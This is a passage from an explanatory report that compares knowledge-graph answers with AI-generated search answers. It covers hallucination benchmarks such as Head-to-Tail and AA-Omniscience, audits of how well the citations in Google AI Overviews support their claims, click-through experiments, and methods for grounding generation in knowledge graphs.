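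For both topics, the overviews generally rejected the conspiracy theory when the query hinted at it, though they often said little more than that it was misinformation. The results were worse for 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For the query "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the overview described control as the point "where critics focus their backlash". Checking each sentence of that answer against a list of facts might find no errors, so the 12.5% measures a kind of failure that Oumi's method would miss.

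The lesser-known theory probably did worse because Google has had longer to deal with the other. Researchers criticised the company in 2015 for prominently displaying claims about aircraft trails, and it responded by moving those results down the page. The ordinary search results for the conspiratorial queries also included links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, a news site for articles by academics, that AI Overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content "to the words in your query".

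## Comparing the two on the same questions

Ojha and Talukdar's workers judged 99.2% of a set of YAGO2 facts correct, and Oumi found that 91% of Google's AI Overviews gave the right answer in February 2026. The first figure counts stored facts and the second counts answers to questions, so they do not show that graph answers are wrong 1% of the time and generated answers 9% of the time. Because the workers checked only facts already in YAGO2, missing facts could not lower its score, whereas Oumi chose its questions before it knew whether Google could answer them. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both systems, grade the answers with the same key, and count the questions each system leaves unanswered.

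### Coverage against accuracy

Suppose researchers put the same 1,000 questions to a knowledge graph and a language model. The graph has a matching triple for 300 of them and answers 97% of those correctly, so it gives 291 right answers, 9 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 700. The model answers all 1,000 and gets 91% right, so it gives 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones.

The graph's answers are more reliable, but the model gives more than three times as many right answers. Which matters more depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the model scores 820 and the graph 282. The graph scores higher only if each wrong answer cancels out more than about 7.6 right ones. A penalty that large may well be justified for questions about drug doses, but hardly for questions about film release years.

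We can compare the two systems' accuracy directly only on the 300 questions that both answered. If the model's 90 errors are spread evenly, 27 fall on these shared questions, three times the graph's 9. But models tend to do worse on the obscure subjects that graphs lack. If 85 of the model's errors are on the other 700 questions, it gets only 5 of the shared ones wrong, fewer than the graph. The two systems are equally accurate on the shared questions if the model is wrong on 3% of them and almost 12% of the rest.

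When a question asks for a list, a generated answer can be accurate but incomplete. Hogan and colleagues asked a model with web search which Fellows of the ACM, the computer scientists' society, came from Europe. It named five people and added no more when the researchers insisted on a complete list. All five were correct, but the society's website listed 201, so the answer covered only 2.5% of them. A knowledge graph would have returned every match it held.

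### Head-to-Tail

The 1,000-question example depends on how quickly a model's accuracy falls as subjects become more obscure. Sun, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2023) measured this in *Head-to-Tail* by turning stored facts into questions. They wanted to know how much of a knowledge graph's content language models could supply from memory, and whether models might one day replace graphs.

The researchers wrote 18,171 questions, about half from DBpedia and the rest from databases of films, books and academic research. For each relation, such as a book's author, they used a question template with a gap for the entity's name, in this case the book's title. The right answer was the one the database gave for that entity and relation. ChatGPT drafted the DBpedia templates, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They left out facts that change over time and most of the databases' newest entries.

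The researchers then ranked entities by popularity, using votes for films, ratings for books and citations for academic articles. DBpedia has no such data, so they counted the triples about each entity instead. They divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In their example, 12 entities have a combined score of 24. The most popular one scores 8 and is the whole head, the next three share another 8, and the last eight score 1 each. In real data, the groups differ far more in size. On IMDb, the film database, the head had 767 titles and the tail had more than 7.5 million.

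Each template supplied equal numbers of questions about head, torso and tail entities. Sun and colleagues asked 16 models these questions without web search. They told the models to give the shortest possible answer, or to reply "unsure" if they did not know. The prompt included a sample question about the capital of an invented country, with "unsure" as the correct reply. ChatGPT marked the answers against the key, and its marks agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840 answers.

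GPT-4 did best, with 30.9% of its answers right and 19.7% wrong or partly wrong. It left the other 49.4% of the questions unanswered.

| GPT-4's answers | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (most popular) | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| Tail (least popular) | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| All questions | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% |

Accuracy fell most steeply for films, from 59.3% in the head to 10.9% in the tail. Even on the most popular tenth of the head, GPT-4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly, partly because the set included academic subjects, which few people write about.

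The popularity of the relation mattered much less than that of the entity. GPT-4 did somewhat better on common relations than on rare ones, but ChatGPT did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rare relations recorded in a graph often concern famous entities, which the training text covers extensively.

GPT-4's overall accuracy on films also depends heavily on how the questions are sampled. It was 41.7% with head, torso and tail weighted equally. If the questions were drawn at random from the film database's entries, almost all would concern the tail, and GPT-4 would score between 11% and 12%. Real searches are probably closer to the equal weighting, since the head, torso and tail had each received about the same number of votes. Even 41.7% may understate GPT-4's accuracy on real film searches, because people rarely look up the most obscure titles in the tail.

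In the 1,000-question example, the model could match the graph on the shared questions only if its error rate was about four times as high on the questions the graph lacked. Among the film questions that GPT-4 attempted, its error rate almost tripled, from 20% in the head to 57% in the tail. Across all subjects, it rose only from 37% to 46%. A model could therefore equal a graph on well-known subjects while doing much worse overall, but its error rate would have to rise more steeply than GPT-4's did.

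### Three figures called the hallucination rate

Sun and colleagues calculate GPT-4's hallucination rate of 19.7% by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. Other researchers divide the number of wrong answers by a different number, which gives a different rate.

One alternative is to count only the questions the model attempted. GPT-4 attempted 50.6% of the questions, so its error rate is 19.7 ÷ 50.6, or 38.9%. Readers need this figure when they already have an answer on the screen. Another alternative is to count only the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 19.7 ÷ 69.1, or 28.5%. This shows how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

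| Wrong answers as a share of | All questions | Attempted questions | Questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph in the 1,000-question example | 0.9% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Model in the 1,000-question example | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-4, head | 23% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, tail | 16% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-4, all questions | 19.7% | 38.9% | 28.5% |

The model in the example answers 91% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate on the last measure is 100%. It never abstains, so all its other answers are wrong.

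GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about popular ones because it abstained more often. It also gave fewer right answers, and a smaller share of the answers it did give were right. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model could partly detect gaps in its knowledge. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones as the entities became more obscure.

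How often a model abstains also depends on its instructions. On the most popular film questions, Sun and colleagues told GPT-4 to give its best guess instead of saying "unsure". The share of right answers rose from 63.5% to 68.8%, and the share of wrong ones from 13.5% to 16.7%. Most of the extra guesses were right, so the original instruction had prevented some correct answers as well as errors.

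### AA-Omniscience and current models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the third measure, which divides by the number of questions not answered correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models had no web access and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

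One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + unanswered)

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it attempted far fewer questions. When the models did answer, GPT-5 was wrong 56% of the time and Haiku 58%, ignoring partially correct answers.

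Artificial Analysis introduced a revised version in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, says the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. The page also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% of its answers right and a net score of 46, so about 22% were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. The table's count of attempts again excludes partially correct answers.

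| Model and year of test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, on a harder set of questions, but its hallucination rate is only 12 percentage points lower. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.1 has fewer of these, but it still guesses on most of them. Carbon answers somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but guesses much less, so its answers are far more likely to be right.

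Other leading models differ just as widely. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a 59% hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page, at 4%.

A low rate can also mean that a model hardly answers anything. Earlier in the autumn, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. It is too small to have stored many expert facts, so it presumably declined almost every question. The graph in the 1,000-question example has a rate of 1.3% for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score, under which a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they first tested.

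Companies' own hallucination rates may measure something different. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% figure and the 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, almost certainly come from different kinds of test, because hallucinations are unlikely to have risen that much in two months.

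The models answered from memory, so none of these figures is an error rate for search answers. In late October, Google was still releasing Carbon only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The results are more useful as a guide to what a model may do when a search finds nothing relevant.

### A model's knowledge counted in triples

Head-to-Tail and AA-Omniscience can only test facts covered by their questions. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the facts instead, and counted them in the same unit as a knowledge graph.

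The researchers started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to list what it knew about him as triples. They then asked the model about each new name in those triples and repeated the process through ten layers. This took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

An automated web check of 1,000 random triples generated by a language model found that 75.5% were true, 19.5% were false, and the rest were plausible but could not be confirmed or refuted. When people checked 100 triples by hand, they judged 75% true and 14% false. For the knowledge graphs NELL and YAGO2, Ojha and Talukdar reported accuracies of 91% and 99%. The model was much less accurate than the graphs, and these figures are about as close as published work comes to a fact-by-fact comparison.

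This still does not compare the two on the same facts. Only 43% of the entities that GPT-4.1 described were in Wikidata. Some of the others were presumably real people and things that Wikidata lacks, but the researchers could not verify 11.3% of the entities. The task also encouraged the model to keep writing, and it produced an average of 16 triples per entity, whereas a person who asks for a birthplace wants one fact. The 19.5% may therefore reflect the extra details in a long generated answer more than the reply to a simple question. GPT-4.1 also had no search results to use.

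### An answer key taken from the graph

Head-to-Tail measured how much of the content of its source databases models such as GPT-4 could reproduce. Sun and colleagues did not test a knowledge graph. They took both the questions and the answer key from the same databases, so a lookup would have covered every question and scored 18,171 out of 18,171. The results therefore cannot show how often the databases were wrong.

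One question was who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The correct answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 answered Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. Palahniuk's novel came out in 2001, so GPT-4 was wrong.

If the database had confused the two novels and named Palahniuk as the author of the 1996 one, GPT-4's false answer would have been marked correct, and a model that answered Woods would have been marked wrong. A lookup in the same database would still have had a perfect score.

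The paper contains a real example of a doubtful answer key, in one of the samples that show ChatGPT how to mark answers. The question is about the author of *The Taming of the Shrew*, published in 2002, and the key lists both William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, who edited Shakespeare's plays for schools. The sample accepts Shakespeare alone, so this key would not penalise a model for leaving Gill out. But it also accepts an answer that names Gill as a co-author.

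Errors in the key cannot explain most of GPT-4's poor result. If 3% of the key was wrong, correcting it could remove at most 3 percentage points from the 19.7% of answers marked wrong. With a more accurate model, the same 3% could reverse the result. Suppose the model in the 1,000-question example gets only 5 of the 300 shared questions wrong, against the graph's 9, and none of the errors overlap. Scoring with a key copied from the graph would count the graph's 9 wrong answers as correct and the model's 9 true answers to the same questions as wrong. The published result would then be 14 errors for the model and none for the graph.

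An answer key drawn from DBpedia can also inflate a language model's score, because DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, which language models train on. If an article gives a false birthplace, the model may repeat it and be marked correct.

AA-Omniscience takes its answers from publications, which avoids the circularity of checking a graph against its own data, but it would be a poor test of a graph because it includes questions that a graph is unlikely to be able to answer. One asks which JavaScript error results from trying to delete a property in a particular way, and a general knowledge graph is unlikely to have a triple for that. SimpleQA, the question set Oumi used, would be more suitable because most of its questions are of a kind that a graph can also answer.

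### The test that is missing

Neither Head-to-Tail nor AA-Omniscience involves a search engine, so neither can show whether generated answers or knowledge graph answers are wrong more often on Google's results page. That would require testing both kinds of answer on live searches and checking them against independent sources.

The researchers would need a sample of real factual queries that reflects how often people make each one. They would probably have to enter each query both as a question and as keywords, because Google shows AI Overviews far more often for questions. They should run both forms at about the same time, in case a fact or a page changes, and repeat each several times, because generated answers vary.

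Judges would then check each answer without knowing which system produced it. They should rely on records such as birth registers, publishers' catalogues and company filings. Wikipedia would be a poor choice because both systems draw on it, so judges would miss any errors copied from it.

For questions that both systems answered, the comparison depends on how often only the graph answer was right and how often only the overview was. Questions that both got right or both got wrong do not show which system is more accurate. Some errors are bound to coincide, since AI Overviews take some of their facts from Google's graph. Researchers should separately report the questions that only one system answered and those that neither answered.

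If graph answers were wrong 3% of the time and overviews 5%, and their errors were unrelated, such a test would need about 1,500 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the graph could answer 30% of the queries, researchers would need about 5,000 queries in all, less than a tenth of the number Xu and colleagues sent to Google. Finding an independent record for each fact would be the slow part, especially for obscure people, whose entries are the hardest to check.

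## Whether a reader can check the answer

A reader who doubts a search answer usually has only the results page and any links it shows. A knowledge graph answer makes one claim, so the reader can check it against one good source if the page names that source. A generated answer usually makes many claims and comes with several links, so the reader has to work out which page should support which claim.

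### Sources for stored facts

Wikidata can store the source of a fact alongside the fact itself. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the painter Diego Velázquez. His dates of birth and death share a single reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary, so a reader who doubts either date knows where to check it. References matter a great deal because Wikidata lets editors record conflicting claims side by side, as long as each has a source.

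Amaral and colleagues extracted a random fifth of Wikidata's entities as they stood in April 2020. Of about 196 million claims, 77% had at least one reference. Some of the others didn't need one, because Wikidata exempts common knowledge (the sun is a star) and claims that can be checked in the subject itself, such as who wrote the Harry Potter books.

The researchers sampled 385 references in each of six languages. Programs checked those that led to suitable machine-readable data, and paid online workers judged most of the rest, with five workers per reference. About 92% of the 2,310 references supported the claim they accompanied, and 67% came from a type of author and publisher that Wikipedia's guidelines treat as reliable.

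The 67% gives each language equal weight. The figure for English was 91%, and most Wikidata references are in English, so the share across the whole graph was probably higher than 67%. Japanese and Spanish references did much worse, at 52% and 55%, mainly because many of them cited Wikipedia. The 92% is somewhat high because the researchers sampled only references with working web addresses. About 13% of the addresses they tried had failed.

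A sound reference can also be hard to use. In a separate sample of links, 68% returned JSON, a data format meant for programs. Some English references led to databases of genes and proteins that only a specialist could interpret. Wikipedia pages were much easier to read, and 98% of the references to them supported the claim. But a reader who checks a Wikidata fact on Wikipedia may only be looking at the page that an editor copied it from. The worst references named a source, such as a database, without linking to a particular page or record, and only 26% of these led to a page that supported the claim.

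### Panels without sources

Most people see stored facts in Google's panels rather than on Wikidata, so a source recorded in the graph doesn't help them if the panel leaves it out. Dario Taraborelli argued in a 2016 Washington Post article, republished by NDTV, that panels often omitted their sources, which "undermines people's ability to verify information". Taraborelli was then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia and Wikidata.

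The article's best example is Hillary Clinton's height. Google's panel had listed it as 5 feet 7 inches, apparently from an unsourced 2007 Wikipedia edit. Wikipedia's editors had since debated and deleted the figure, but the panel showed none of this. Google later replaced the panel with a featured snippet that gave her height as "5 feet tall, maybe 5'2", which was also wrong. The snippet at least linked to its source, CelebHeights.com, so readers could judge how far to trust it.

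Leaving out the source also hides disagreement. The geographer Mark Graham and his colleague Heather Ford compared how Wikipedia and Google's panels presented Jerusalem. Wikipedia had almost 1,500 words on the city's contested status, and the panel had none of that detail.

Google had already improved some panels by then. Doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic checked the medical panels, and panels about food linked to a US government nutrition database. More recently, the AI-written summary in the panel about Patricia Arquette listed its sources. No recent study seems to have counted how many facts in Google's panels come with a source, so it is unclear how far Taraborelli's complaint still applies.

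### An audit of 98,020 claims

AI Overviews nearly always come with links. Every one of the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one, and the average was eight. But the average overview contained about 13 factual claims, so checking them all could mean reading eight pages.

The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to do this reading. It first split each overview into claims that could stand alone. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for example, became 13 claims, including the dates, the city and several of the channels showing it. The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave it one of five labels. This produced 98,020 verdicts on 7,491 overviews. The other 92 overviews contained no checkable claims or cited only social media.

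| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Looser or less specific support | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page has 2023) | 1.4% |
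| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No mention of the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three labels as inconsistent with the sources, for a total of 11.0%. A stricter reader might add some of the vague claims. For example, the cited pages gave no end time for the 2026 Oscars. One gave the previous year's end time, 10:30 p.m., and another gave the ceremony's usual length.

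Two people checked both stages of the process. In 100 overviews, they found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but that the model had missed 273 other facts, so the audit doesn't cover roughly one fact in six. In the NFL example, the list of claims leaves out ESPN, the first channel the overview named.

The same people then checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 that counted against Google. The other two verdicts were too favorable. But 20 per label is a small sample, so a label with no mistakes in its 20 could still be wrong up to about 14% of the time.

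A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social platforms, which made up 14% of the links, so a claim that came from a video would have counted as omitted. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of inconsistent claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, which they present as a lower bound.

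That bound is probably too generous to Google. It counts claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them, but under the study's definitions, a supporting video would only change their label from incorrect to ambiguous. Counting only the omitted claims as supported lowers the share to about 6.7%.

Live data caused the opposite error, in which correct answers failed the check. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category were consistent with their sources, by far the lowest share for any topic. Most of these overviews answered questions such as "weather today" with temperatures and wind speeds that, according to the researchers, came from Google's structured weather feeds. The overviews also linked to weather sites, which update constantly, and the numbers had changed by the time the program saved those pages, often hours or days later. An overview that correctly gave the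 temperature as 14 degrees would fail the check if the page had since changed to 11, and a reader who opened the link that evening would find the same mismatch.

A reader who repeats a search later is also unlikely to see the same set of links. When a query produced an overview on two different days, the two sets of links were identical only 0.24% of the time. On average, about 16% of all the links across the two sets appeared in both.

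Although 11% of claims lacked support, only 42% of the overviews had every claim supported. The failures still clustered in some answers, because only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have passed completely if failures had been spread at random. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. The reputation of the cited sites gives readers little help in spotting these overviews, because Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of how accurately overviews represented them.

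### Health questions

A second audit found much weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, published in autumn 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. They collected the answers between 16 and 18 September.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and found 24,060 statements in 3,474 overviews. About half were claims with links to pages that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no link. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements they could not settle because a cited page was unreadable.

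HallOumi, a public model from Oumi, then checked whether the cited pages supported each linked statement. Only 47.1% of the statements passed. One that failed this check was advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. Human coders judged 100 of the statements and found that 67 had support. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67 (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (a specificity of 90.9%). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the result:

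corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The best estimate is therefore that 56.7% of the linked statements had support. The confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements.

Only about 40% of the statements, counting both those without links and the linked ones that HallOumi scored, had a link that led to support. Pages cited elsewhere in the overview may have supported some of the unlinked statements, but a reader would have had to guess which pages.

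About 9% of the overviews cited no sources. This was more common for the riskiest questions (17.6%) than for the least risky (6.4%). The gap was much smaller among short, single questions (7.5% versus 4.3%), so long, complicated queries seem to explain part of it.

### Supported answers and good answers

HealthBench also has a physician-written marking scheme for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the overviews. In a separate check, the model's marks agreed with physicians' marks slightly more closely than physicians' marks agreed with one another.

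The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false or misleading statements accounted for 11%. The physicians had written the scoring schemes for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews.

The marking scheme listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. Overviews did better on emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 answers referred the person to care with suitable urgency.

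Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the share of an overview's statements that were supported and its combined score for accuracy and completeness, although they had expected better-supported overviews to score higher. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without links scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with links. For short, single questions the correlation was 0.06, which is still very weak.

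The researchers suggest that the pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, or that the model may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves. Google may also find some of the links after the model has written the text, which would fit the company's statement that it identifies supporting pages while generating a response.

A link may still be useful for checking a particular claim. The correlation compares whole overviews, and most of the lost points were for things the overviews left out. An overview with four true, fully supported sentences could still score badly because it lacked a fifth. HallOumi's mistakes would also have weakened any real relationship. A fairer test would compare how often individual claims with and without support were true, but neither audit did this.

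### Why the audits disagree

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, while Agnoli and colleagues found about 43%, even after the correction. Oumi's figure for Gemini 3 was 33%. The three audits differed in almost every part of their method.

| Audit | Questions | Text used for the check | Judge | Unit | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages the overview cites | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Single fact | 11% |
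| Oumi | Short factual questions | Linked passages | HallOumi++ | Claim | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | HallOumi, corrected | Paragraph or bullet point | 43% |

Harder questions, which Agnoli and colleagues give as one reason for the gap, seem to explain only a small part of it. In their results, HallOumi passed 52% of statements in answers to the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex. Limiting the sample to short, single questions raised the overall share only from 47% to 50%. The health topic can't be the main reason either, because health had the highest support of any topic in the earlier audit, at 95%, though from only 74 overviews.

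The choice of text to check against probably matters more. Suppose an overview says that the novelist Ilse Varga was born in Graz, and the link beside that sentence leads to an interview that doesn't mention her birthplace. Further down, the overview cites a biography for a claim about her novels, and the biography's opening paragraph says she was born in Graz. Xu and colleagues would count the birthplace as supported because they searched every cited page. Agnoli and colleagues would look only at the interview and count it as unsupported. Oumi would probably also reject it if the link to the biography led to a passage about the novels, since Oumi did not read the rest of the page.

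The judges also applied different standards. Grok's labels included "vague" for loose support, which still counted in Google's favour, and both of its known mistakes were too lenient. HallOumi's only labels were supported and unsupported, and it marked as unsupported about a quarter of the statements that people accepted. The correction in the health audit accounts for these rejections, but Oumi's published 33% is uncorrected.

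The effect of checking single facts rather than whole paragraphs is harder to predict. Splitting an answer into single facts produces many easy ones, such as the claim that the NFL Draft is a three-day event, which lower the unsupported share. But a whole paragraph passed the health audit if half of its factual sentences had support, so some unsupported sentences went uncounted.

Nobody seems to have run these methods on the same set of overviews, so it isn't known how much of the gap each difference explains. The health audit comes closest to what happens when a reader clicks the link beside a sentence. Few readers would open all eight pages to find one fact, so Xu and colleagues' figure is better for judging whether an overview as a whole reflects its sources.

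### How often readers click

Most readers don't open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI Overview and 15% of those without one. They clicked a source inside the overview about 1% of the time.

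These figures don't prove that overviews discourage clicking. Google shows overviews more often for questions, and someone with a simple question may not have planned to open a page. Agarwal and Sen (2026) addressed this problem with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and tracked their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026.

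A browser extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The third got AI Mode for every search. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

For searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those who couldn't. No such click followed 72% of these searches when the overview was visible and 54% when it was hidden. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision of the paper gives slightly larger effects, with clicks down 39.8% instead of 38%.

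The effect on clicking came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no difference. The position wasn't random, so searches with an overview at the top may have differed from those with one lower down.

Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that means clicks on searches with an overview, users clicked these links roughly three times per hundred such searches. That rate is higher than Pew found a year earlier but still very low, given that most of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained at least one unsupported claim.

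A click is only a rough sign of checking. Some people click to read more or buy something, and others check an answer without clicking, by comparing it with the headlines below or searching again. Many answers, such as the year of a film the reader half remembers, also need no checking. Neither study asked people why they clicked, so the share who meant to verify an answer could be lower than the share who opened a source.

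People did not seem to miss the overviews or to think they made the information worse. In a survey after the experiment, both groups rated the quality of information on Google at about 4 out of 5. The AI Mode group was less satisfied and clicked through only 0.36 times per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many people in that group dropped out or got around the extension, so this comparison is less reliable.

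There is no similar experiment for graph answers, but the group without overviews provides some indirect evidence. The extension removed only the overviews, leaving any knowledge panels and featured snippets on the page. More than half of this group's searches that would have triggered an overview still ended without a click to another site. Some of these people had probably read an answer elsewhere on the page and accepted it without opening a source.

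## Generating answers from a knowledge graph

A language model can also write its answer from a knowledge graph instead of from web pages. The reader gets ordinary prose, and the system can show where each stored fact came from. In most such systems, the model translates the question into a graph query, reads stored facts along with the question, or proposes answers that a program then checks against the graph.

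### Translating the question into a query

*Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (Salnikov, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of which star of *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. To answer it with a query, a system first finds the identifiers for *Titanic* and Los Angeles. A model then writes the query in a formal language such as SPARQL or Cypher. The query amounts to two triples with the same unknown, (*Titanic*, cast member, ?) and (?, place of birth, Los Angeles). The database returns every entity that fits both, here Leonardo DiCaprio, and a model turns the result into a sentence. Because the query uses "cast member" in place of "star", it would also return an extra from Los Angeles if the graph listed one.

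*Fact Finder* (Steinigen, Teucher and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to PrimeKG, a medical graph with about four million relationships. The system replaced names in the question with the graph's preferred terms, such as "ethanol" for "alcohol", and gave the model a list of the graph's entity and relation types. The model then wrote a Cypher query, or returned an error message if the graph had no suitable relations. The system ran the query and had a model phrase the result using only what the graph returned. Users could see the query, which let experts check how the system had interpreted the question.

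The researchers wrote 69 test questions with correct queries, including one asking which diseases have only treatments without side effects. With GPT-4o, about 78% of the entities the system retrieved were correct, and it retrieved about 78% of the correct entities. A language model acting as judge rated the system's answers more correct than those of a model without the graph in 94.12% of cases. The judge also compared the system's written answers with the graph's results and rated 89.13% of them correct and 80.43% complete.

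The percentages match 48 of 51 comparisons and 41 and 37 of 46 answers, so neither test seems to have covered all 69 questions. A bigger problem is that an answer was counted as correct if it contained only facts that the graph had returned, so a true statement from the other model's memory would have counted as an error. The 94.12% therefore shows mainly that a system with access to the graph reproduces the graph better than one without. The 89.13% is more informative because it shows that the model added or changed something in about one answer in nine, even when it was given the facts and instructed to use nothing else.

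Steinigen and colleagues also ran a deliberately wrong query for each question to see if the model would notice. GPT-4o declined to answer 65 of the 69 questions but answered three in full, and GPT-4 Turbo answered five. The failures were mostly counts, yes-or-no answers and long answers. A count is hard to check because the number alone doesn't show what the query counted. The wrong queries in this test returned unrelated results, and a model would probably find it harder to spot results that were almost right.

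### Giving the model stored facts to read

A system can also rely more on the model to find the answer. For the *Titanic* question, it would fetch triples about the film and its cast, including each actor's birthplace, and add them as text to the model's input. The model would then use them to identify the actor who fits the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation with triples in place of web passages. This method doesn't depend on one exact query, but the model has to pick out the relevant facts from many others and may mix them with information from its training.

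*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DataGemma, in which Google tried two ways of generating answers with a knowledge graph. Google adapted its small open models to use Data Commons, a public graph of statistics from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. In one version, the model wrote a question beside each number in its answer, and the system looked up the stored figure and displayed it next to the model's figure.

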